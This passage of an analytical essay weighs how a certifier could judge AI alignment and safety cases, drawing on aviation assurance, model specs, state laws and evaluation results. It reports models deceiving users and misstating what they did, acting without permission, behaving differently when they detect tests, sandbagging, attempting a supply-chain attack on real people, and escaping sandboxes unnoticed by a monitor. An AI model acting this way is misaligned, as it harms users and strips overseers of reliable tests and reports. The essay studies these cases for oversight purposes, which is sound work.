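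The paper's method for deciding which defeaters to investigate first is more immediately useful. Priority depends on how much a defeater could reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it threatens the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve.

A simple way to combine most of these is to calculate the expected loss of confidence per day of work. Suppose one objection is that testers gave the model poor hacking tools. It has a 40% chance of being right, would reduce confidence by 30 percentage points if it were, and would take 30 days to investigate. That gives 0.4 × 30 / 30 = 0.4 points a day. Another objection is that the scoring software recorded some successful attacks as failures. It has a 5% chance of being right, would reduce confidence by 40 points and would take one day to investigate. That gives 0.05 × 40 / 1 = 2 points a day, so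 the team should investigate it first.

This ordering works well if the team will eventually investigate every doubt. But if the launch date arrives first, the team may have cleared many doubts that were easy to investigate and left the one about hacking tools unexamined, even though it has the larger expected effect (12 points against 2). A certifier should therefore ask which doubts the developer postponed.

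Barrett and colleagues recommend pictures over text for the executives who decide on deployment, who may have little technical background. The picture's content matters more than its format. A single coloured dial reading "low risk" would have hidden nearly everything important in METR's October verdict. A diagram with a strong mark beside limited capability and weak marks beside monitoring and misalignment detection would have shown executives that the conclusion might not hold for the next model.

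### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive and was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

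OpenAI judged its newest model by its own standard and decided to shelve it. Ray (2026) quotes the company's description of the result in the title, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jain told the Journal that the model had regressed and was not reliable enough to release safely.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor is easier than applying an absolute standard, because the company can run the same tests on both. But if the predecessor was too deceptive, a new model could match it and still be unsafe. Small declines that the company accepts with each new model could also add up, unless it keeps comparing new models with a fixed reference.

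OpenAI's decision was also easier to justify than Anthropic's conclusion. Testers had seen the model mislead users, so OpenAI had a confirmed defeater and didn't need to know how many other faults the tests had missed. Anthropic had to argue from *not* finding severe hidden misalignment, and the strength of that argument depends on how good the search was. The Astra decision is therefore good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but little evidence about whether OpenAI could recognise a dangerous model that passed them.

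A company that cancels a model's release may also still use the model internally. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe both inside the company and when it ships models to users. Several of the routes to disaster in Anthropic's reports, such as sabotaging safety research, don't require a public release.

### What the law requires

Developers face growing legal duties, mainly in American states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

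Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

None of these duties defines a sufficient safety argument. Publishing a framework makes a developer's standard visible, but the developer still writes it. California's law, for instance, requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses. A yearly audit requirement sets how often someone must check, but not how much confidence the argument must provide. If the auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, the company could pass with a risk report like the one that METR found far from adequate.

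In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing and verification is premature, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anybody could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants the evidence published so that standards can develop, which is hard to reconcile with the redactions in METR's November assessment.

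This is a strong objection to treating a clean audit as proof of safety, but audits could still be useful. METR's most concrete corrections were factual. A survey answer had been counted wrongly, and training pressure was not clearly negligible. An auditor with access to the records could look for errors like these without an agreed definition of "enough", and could require a company to correct them before relying on the argument.

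## What standards would a certifier of AI alignment need?

No authority certifies that an AI model is *aligned*, meaning that it pursues the aims people intended. METR and the developers have had to judge that claim anyway, without agreed criteria. The Overarching Properties are an obvious candidate because they were written for technology with no settled objectives. Daw and Holloway argue that the properties can apply beyond aircraft. They find only four places where the official text depends on aviation, including the definition of a failure condition and the references to assurance levels, and they think these are not difficult to adapt.

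They are probably right about the wording. The harder problem is that the text relies on several assumptions about the product and its stakeholders, most of which don't hold for a general-purpose model.

### Intent: whose wishes count?

Intent requires a correct and complete record of what the stakeholders want. OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, and the constitution that Anthropic wrote and published for Claude might serve as such records. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

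OpenAI's Model Spec has features that a certifier would want: it is public, each version is dated, and it ranks instructions so that a reader can work out which takes precedence in a conflict. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". Aviation uses the defined intended behavior for the same purpose.

A certifier could test the Spec by giving two reviewers a hundred difficult situations and asking each separately what the model should do. If they disagree about thirty, the Spec doesn't define the intended behaviour in those cases, and no later test can show whether the model got them right. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, which suggests that such a trial would find gaps.

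The constitution would probably do worse on this test, because people who agree that a model should have a good character often disagree about what a good character would do. But some of its requirements are precise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the requirement that Claude should behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed", which testers can at least try to check.

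Both documents mainly record the wishes of the company that wrote them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers who build products on the model direct it within those boundaries, and users direct it within what the developers allow. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. The public can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes, but the public has no vote.

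Holloway defines stakeholders as people who have both an interest in the product and the authority to influence its design. Airline passengers lack that authority, but the definition of desired behavior includes regulations and the safety assessment, which protect them. The new state laws on frontier models do little to specify how a model should behave, so people who never use the model depend largely on the developer's voluntary commitments. Some of these are substantial. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) declares human safety and human rights paramount, in a set of principles that Mowshowitz says the 2026 version leaves unchanged.

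OpenAI recently moved the principle of controlling side effects from a level that nobody can override to one that users can override. Side effects often fall on people other than the user, so a certifier should ask why the user is allowed to waive those people's protection. The change may make little practical difference, because other rules against harm still apply.

The official text also lets an applicant assume, without support, that the stakeholders know enough to express what they want. That assumption is reasonable for a cockpit horn, but much less so for a model that advises people and acts on their behalf. OpenAI concedes that models often work in situations with no morally correct answer that everyone can agree on. Under the October Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the model should consider how users might respond if they had more information or time to think, but should not treat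 its prediction as a decision they have already made.

The Spec partly records a procedure for finding out what people want, so some of the desired behaviour isn't determined until somebody uses the model. The certifier should require the applicant to support the assumption, for instance by asking users afterwards whether they endorse what the model inferred about their wishes.

The specification also changes over time. OpenAI aims to write its Model Spec for about zero to three months ahead of the present. When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, the company adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sometimes justified because the rule was wrong. But an applicant who can rewrite the specification after seeing the results can always pass, so the certifier has to decide which version applies before testing starts and review every later edit.

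### Correctness without a list of conditions

If the October Spec is the record, no current OpenAI model possesses Correctness on a literal reading. The company acknowledged when it published the Spec that its models did not yet fully meet it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report. Few people would expect perfection from a learned model, so the applicant would have to state how often each kind of failure is tolerable. A rate of one in a thousand might be acceptable for needlessly rude answers but not for sabotaged programs.

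The product must also behave correctly under all *known* normal and abnormal conditions. Holloway explains that "known" excludes circumstances that neither the developers nor the regulators are aware of. This exception is small for the horn box, whose maker can list the temperatures and pressures it will meet. For a general-purpose model, the conditions include anything a person might type and any file or website the model might open. OpenAI says that real use contains many unusual cases that appear only at scale, so an exception for unknown conditions could cover most of the model's failures. Some users also search for inputs that make the model misbehave, while pilots have no reason to try to make a horn fail.

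OpenAI has a set of tests that covers as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. This is a sensible way to find rules that a model has misunderstood, but it can't measure how often the model breaks them. If a rule has five examples, a model that breaks it 45% of the time would still pass all five about 5% of the time.

The applicant could instead test the model on a sample of real conversations, which should give a fair estimate of its average behaviour as long as people keep using it the same way. Or the applicant could seek approval for one use, such as writing code in named projects with a fixed set of tools, where it is possible to write a useful list of conditions. This narrow approval gives up much of the commercial appeal of a general-purpose model, but Correctness for a single use is the only version a certifier could plausibly judge now.

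### Innocuity and what training adds

Innocuity covers the parts of a product that the specification doesn't require. Nobody can point to the superfluous parts of a neural network the way an engineer can point to the data logger on the horn's circuit board, so a certifier would have to ask about the network's abilities and tendencies instead. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach unwanted behaviour by accident, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

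Behaviour that breaks a rule in the Spec is a failure of Correctness. Innocuity is useful for dangerous behaviour that breaks no rule. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests models before release, measured a good example by giving models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

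No sensible specification would forbid a model from doing arithmetic without writing out the steps. But developers often rely on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and the more a model can do without writing, the less there is for those monitors to read. If the safety assessment relies on written reasoning, this ability could compromise it, as the horn box's data logger did.

No one could make a complete list of such abilities. The runway system's engineers could at least have listed bad *outputs*, since each unit sends only two numbers, but no short list would cover the bad outputs of a model that writes and runs programs. The applicant would have to argue that the controls around the model can handle unwanted tendencies that nobody has identified.

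### When the product recognises the test

The horn box can't detect that it is in a pressure chamber and behave well only for the test. The closest precedent for a product that does this is Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015 the company admitted that their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests lasted. People had written that software deliberately, so investigators could look for the code and ask who ordered it. A language model can learn through training to detect tests and behave differently during them, without anyone having intended it.

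In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and even if it does believe it, its behavior might not change.

Other evidence is closer to behaviour. Anthropic audited the same model with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal state. According to cheema, those readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, so a certifier can't tell from the figure whether the audit made the model look better or worse.

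*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment tested one added line in one artificial environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

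Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and naming the wrong purpose moved the results in the opposite direction. A certifier therefore can't correct for test awareness by lowering every score by a fixed amount.

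A misaligned model that detects a test and acts to gain approval would generally behave well, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of alignment, and ten thousand more tests of the same kind would add little. The calculations that estimate a failure rate from failure-free tests assume that the product meets the same conditions in testing as in service. That assumption fails if the model's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested.

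Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret, though a model may say it thought nothing was real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people, meaning an attack through software or services they rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

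This seems right, with one qualification from Hsu and Arnesen's results. A model may fail a test because it has misunderstood the purpose, which could explain an overcautious refusal fairly well but is a poor excuse for an attack.

### Candidate standards

A certifier could assemble standards for these arguments partly from published proposals and partly by inference from aviation.

A certifier should fix the required confidence before anyone sees the evidence. This is an inference from aviation, where the assurance level determines the objectives before the applicant has results to show. In its *System Card* (2026) for two newer models, Anthropic explains that it changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain after recent incidents. If a certifier had required a "very low" rating in advance, that change would have ended the approval. With no fixed requirement,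 the company could change the rating and continue. But nobody knows how to measure, say, 99% confidence in alignment, so the threshold may be badly wrong. The certifier should be free to correct it for the next applicant, but not to lower it for the current one.

The certifier should also weigh each piece of evidence by how likely a misaligned model is to produce it. This is Bloomfield and Rushby's test for evidence, applied to models. An applicant could deliberately train some models to have bad aims, run its usual tests on them and report how many pass. The result would be only a rough guide to how often misaligned models pass, because accidental misalignment may look quite different from the deliberate kind. But if most of the deliberately misaligned models pass, the certifier should put little weight on a pass.

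Independent reviewers should search for defeaters and have access to material that isn't public. Gohar and colleagues suggest third-party assessment of defeaters, and METR's reviews are the closest thing to a trial of this standard. Those reviews found weaknesses that weren't apparent from the public report, and preparing for one led Anthropic to find transcripts it had missed. But each additional person with access to a developer's systems increases the risk that something valuable will be leaked or stolen. Qualified reviewers are also scarce, and many have worked for the companies they would review or hope to.

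A certifier should issue separate findings on whether the model is aligned and whether it is too weak to do serious harm. Anthropic already argues separately that its model has limited covert capability and that it is not misaligned, and METR's October verdict relied much more on the claim of limited capability. Requiring separate findings would extend their practice. With a single verdict, readers could miss that a model's successor may not share its weakness, and Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability with scale as a limitation of its argument.

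The finding that the model is weak also needs evidence that it wasn't failing tests on purpose, which O'Brien calls *sandbagging* in *Evaluation Awareness*. Many readers may take "alignment not shown" to mean "misaligned".

The practice of recording residual doubts comes from Assurance 2.0 and gives later reviewers something to check when a model misbehaves. But a long list of doubts can look so candid that nobody asks whether the applicant should have resolved them. Each entry should therefore specify the observation that would reopen it.

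Cotra has argued for publishing the evidence about risk. Aviation is a poor model for this because companies rarely release their assurance cases. Published reasons let outsiders find mistakes and let the next applicant see what the certifier expects, but they may also help attackers. A detailed account of what a monitor misses could also end up in the next model's training data. The certifier could withhold such details but state, for each omission, whether it strengthens or weakens the case.

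Finally, an approval should list the events that would require a new judgment. This is another inference from aviation, where makers must provide instructions for keeping an approved design airworthy. Holloway's memorandum leaves continued airworthiness aside, but he imagines that applicants would probably have to show later that a product still has the properties. For a model, the events might include further training, access to new tools, a jump in measured ability or a serious incident. Developers update models often, so a broad list would require the certifier to reassess them constantly. A company might also hide an incident that could lead to the loss of its approval, so someone outside the company needs a way to detect incidents.

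### One argument under these standards

Suppose a developer wants to use a new model for internal coding work for six months. Before any testing, the certifier requires no more than a 1% chance of serious harm in that time. The developer submits this argument:

- **Conclusion.** The model is safe for internal coding work.
- **Premise 1.** It had an opportunity to hide a flaw in each of 1,000 simulated coding tasks, and it never did.
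- **Premise 2.** A second model reviews every code change. Engineers planted 100 flaws, and it found 95.
- **Premise 3.** The model failed all 50 tasks in which testers asked it to plan and conceal a major act of sabotage.
- **Reasoning.** A model does no serious harm if it doesn't try to sabotage code, the reviewing model would notice and it lacks the skill for anything worse.

Every premise is true and relevant, but the first is much weaker than it looks. Even if the model never recognised a test, 1,000 clean tasks would rule out only hidden flaw rates above 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A model that does 20,000 tasks a day could then produce 60 hidden flaws a day, and a reviewing model that catches 95% would miss three of them. If a misaligned model would usually recognise the simulation, the clean record gives little support even for the 0.3% limit.

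The 95% in Premise 2 applies to flaws that engineers chose, but a misaligned model would choose its own. AISI tested something similar by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, and AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

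The developer's case therefore depends mainly on Premise 3. Applying the standards might give these results:

| Standard | Result for this argument |
|---|---|
| Confidence fixed beforehand | The limit is a 1% chance of serious harm. The developer gave no figure, so the certifier has to estimate one |
| Evidence weighed against misalignment | Premise 1 counts for little. Premise 3 counts for more if the model was trying |
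| Independent search with full access | Reviewers find that the reviewing model never sees changes to the scripts that assemble the software. The developer fixes this |
| Separate findings | Too weak for serious harm: supported. Aligned: not shown |
| Residual doubts | The model may have failed the 50 tasks deliberately. The certifier accepts this doubt because a copy trained to succeed at such tasks also failed |
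| Published reasons | The certifier publishes everything except which planted flaws the reviewing model missed, and states that this omission weakens the case |
| Triggers | The approval ends if the model gets further training or new access, succeeds at any of the 50 tasks, or causes a serious incident |

Suppose the certifier now estimates a 4% chance that the model has the skill for serious sabotage and a 20% chance that the controls would fail against a model with that skill. Assuming the worst about the model's aims, the chance of serious harm is 4% × 20% = 0.8%, which is within the limit. The certifier could approve the model for six months in the named projects. If there is a 40% chance that its successor has the skill, the same calculation gives 8%, and the developer would need better controls or real evidence of alignment.

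The 4% and 20% are still judgments, and another certifier might reasonably choose 10% and 30%, which would exceed the limit. The standards make it easy to see which estimate determines the outcome and when the approval should end, but they don't remove that disagreement.

### Would a certificate lend false authority?

A sceptic could accept all these standards and still oppose having a certifier, arguing that no evidence available today could establish that a highly capable model is aligned. Judging that evidence by a formal procedure would then only make a guess seem more authoritative than it is.

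The pessimism about evidence has good support. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that "Alignment is not solved" and that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches (fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing) and acknowledges that each falls short in some way.

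The shortcomings may also share a cause. A sufficiently capable misaligned model might recognise the tests, keep its plans out of its written reasoning and choose sabotage that the monitor misses. Adding more kinds of evidence helps much less if one ability can defeat them all. A certificate could also give false reassurance, just as the Nimrod aircraft had a completed safety case when it caught fire. Customers and politicians would see the certificate, but few would read the finding that alignment was not shown.

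If no highly capable model meets the standard for alignment, a certifier can refuse them all. The public would at least learn from the refusals what developers have been unable to establish. But a certifier who refuses every model will come under heavy pressure to relax the standard, especially when developers' competitors abroad face no such test. Fixing the threshold in advance wouldn't prevent the certifier from relaxing it, but would make the change easier to notice.

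Defenders of certification can also point out that developers already use similar arguments to decide whether to use these models, and no outside reviewer can stop them. This is only partly convincing, because people usually discount what a company says about its own product and would probably trust an independent certificate more. A mistaken certificate could therefore do more damage than a mistaken company report.

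The evidence is also better than the sceptic suggests, at least for some models. Writing in a personal capacity, Taylor thinks that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, and can usually find hidden goals that researchers have planted, provided the model is aware of those goals. A certifier could use experiments with planted goals to estimate the chance that a misaligned model would pass. But Taylor adds that we may be in "easy-mode" compared with what more capable systems will bring, and the sceptic is worried about those systems.

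The most convincing reply is to limit what the certificate claims. The sceptic is right that nobody should now certify a highly capable model as aligned. The objection is much weaker against an approval that covers one named use under stated controls, relies on the model's limited abilities, and records that alignment has not been shown. Such approvals will become harder to justify as models improve. Once a model can probably defeat the controls, the certifier can no longer rely on its limited abilities and must refuse approval unless there is evidence of alignment.
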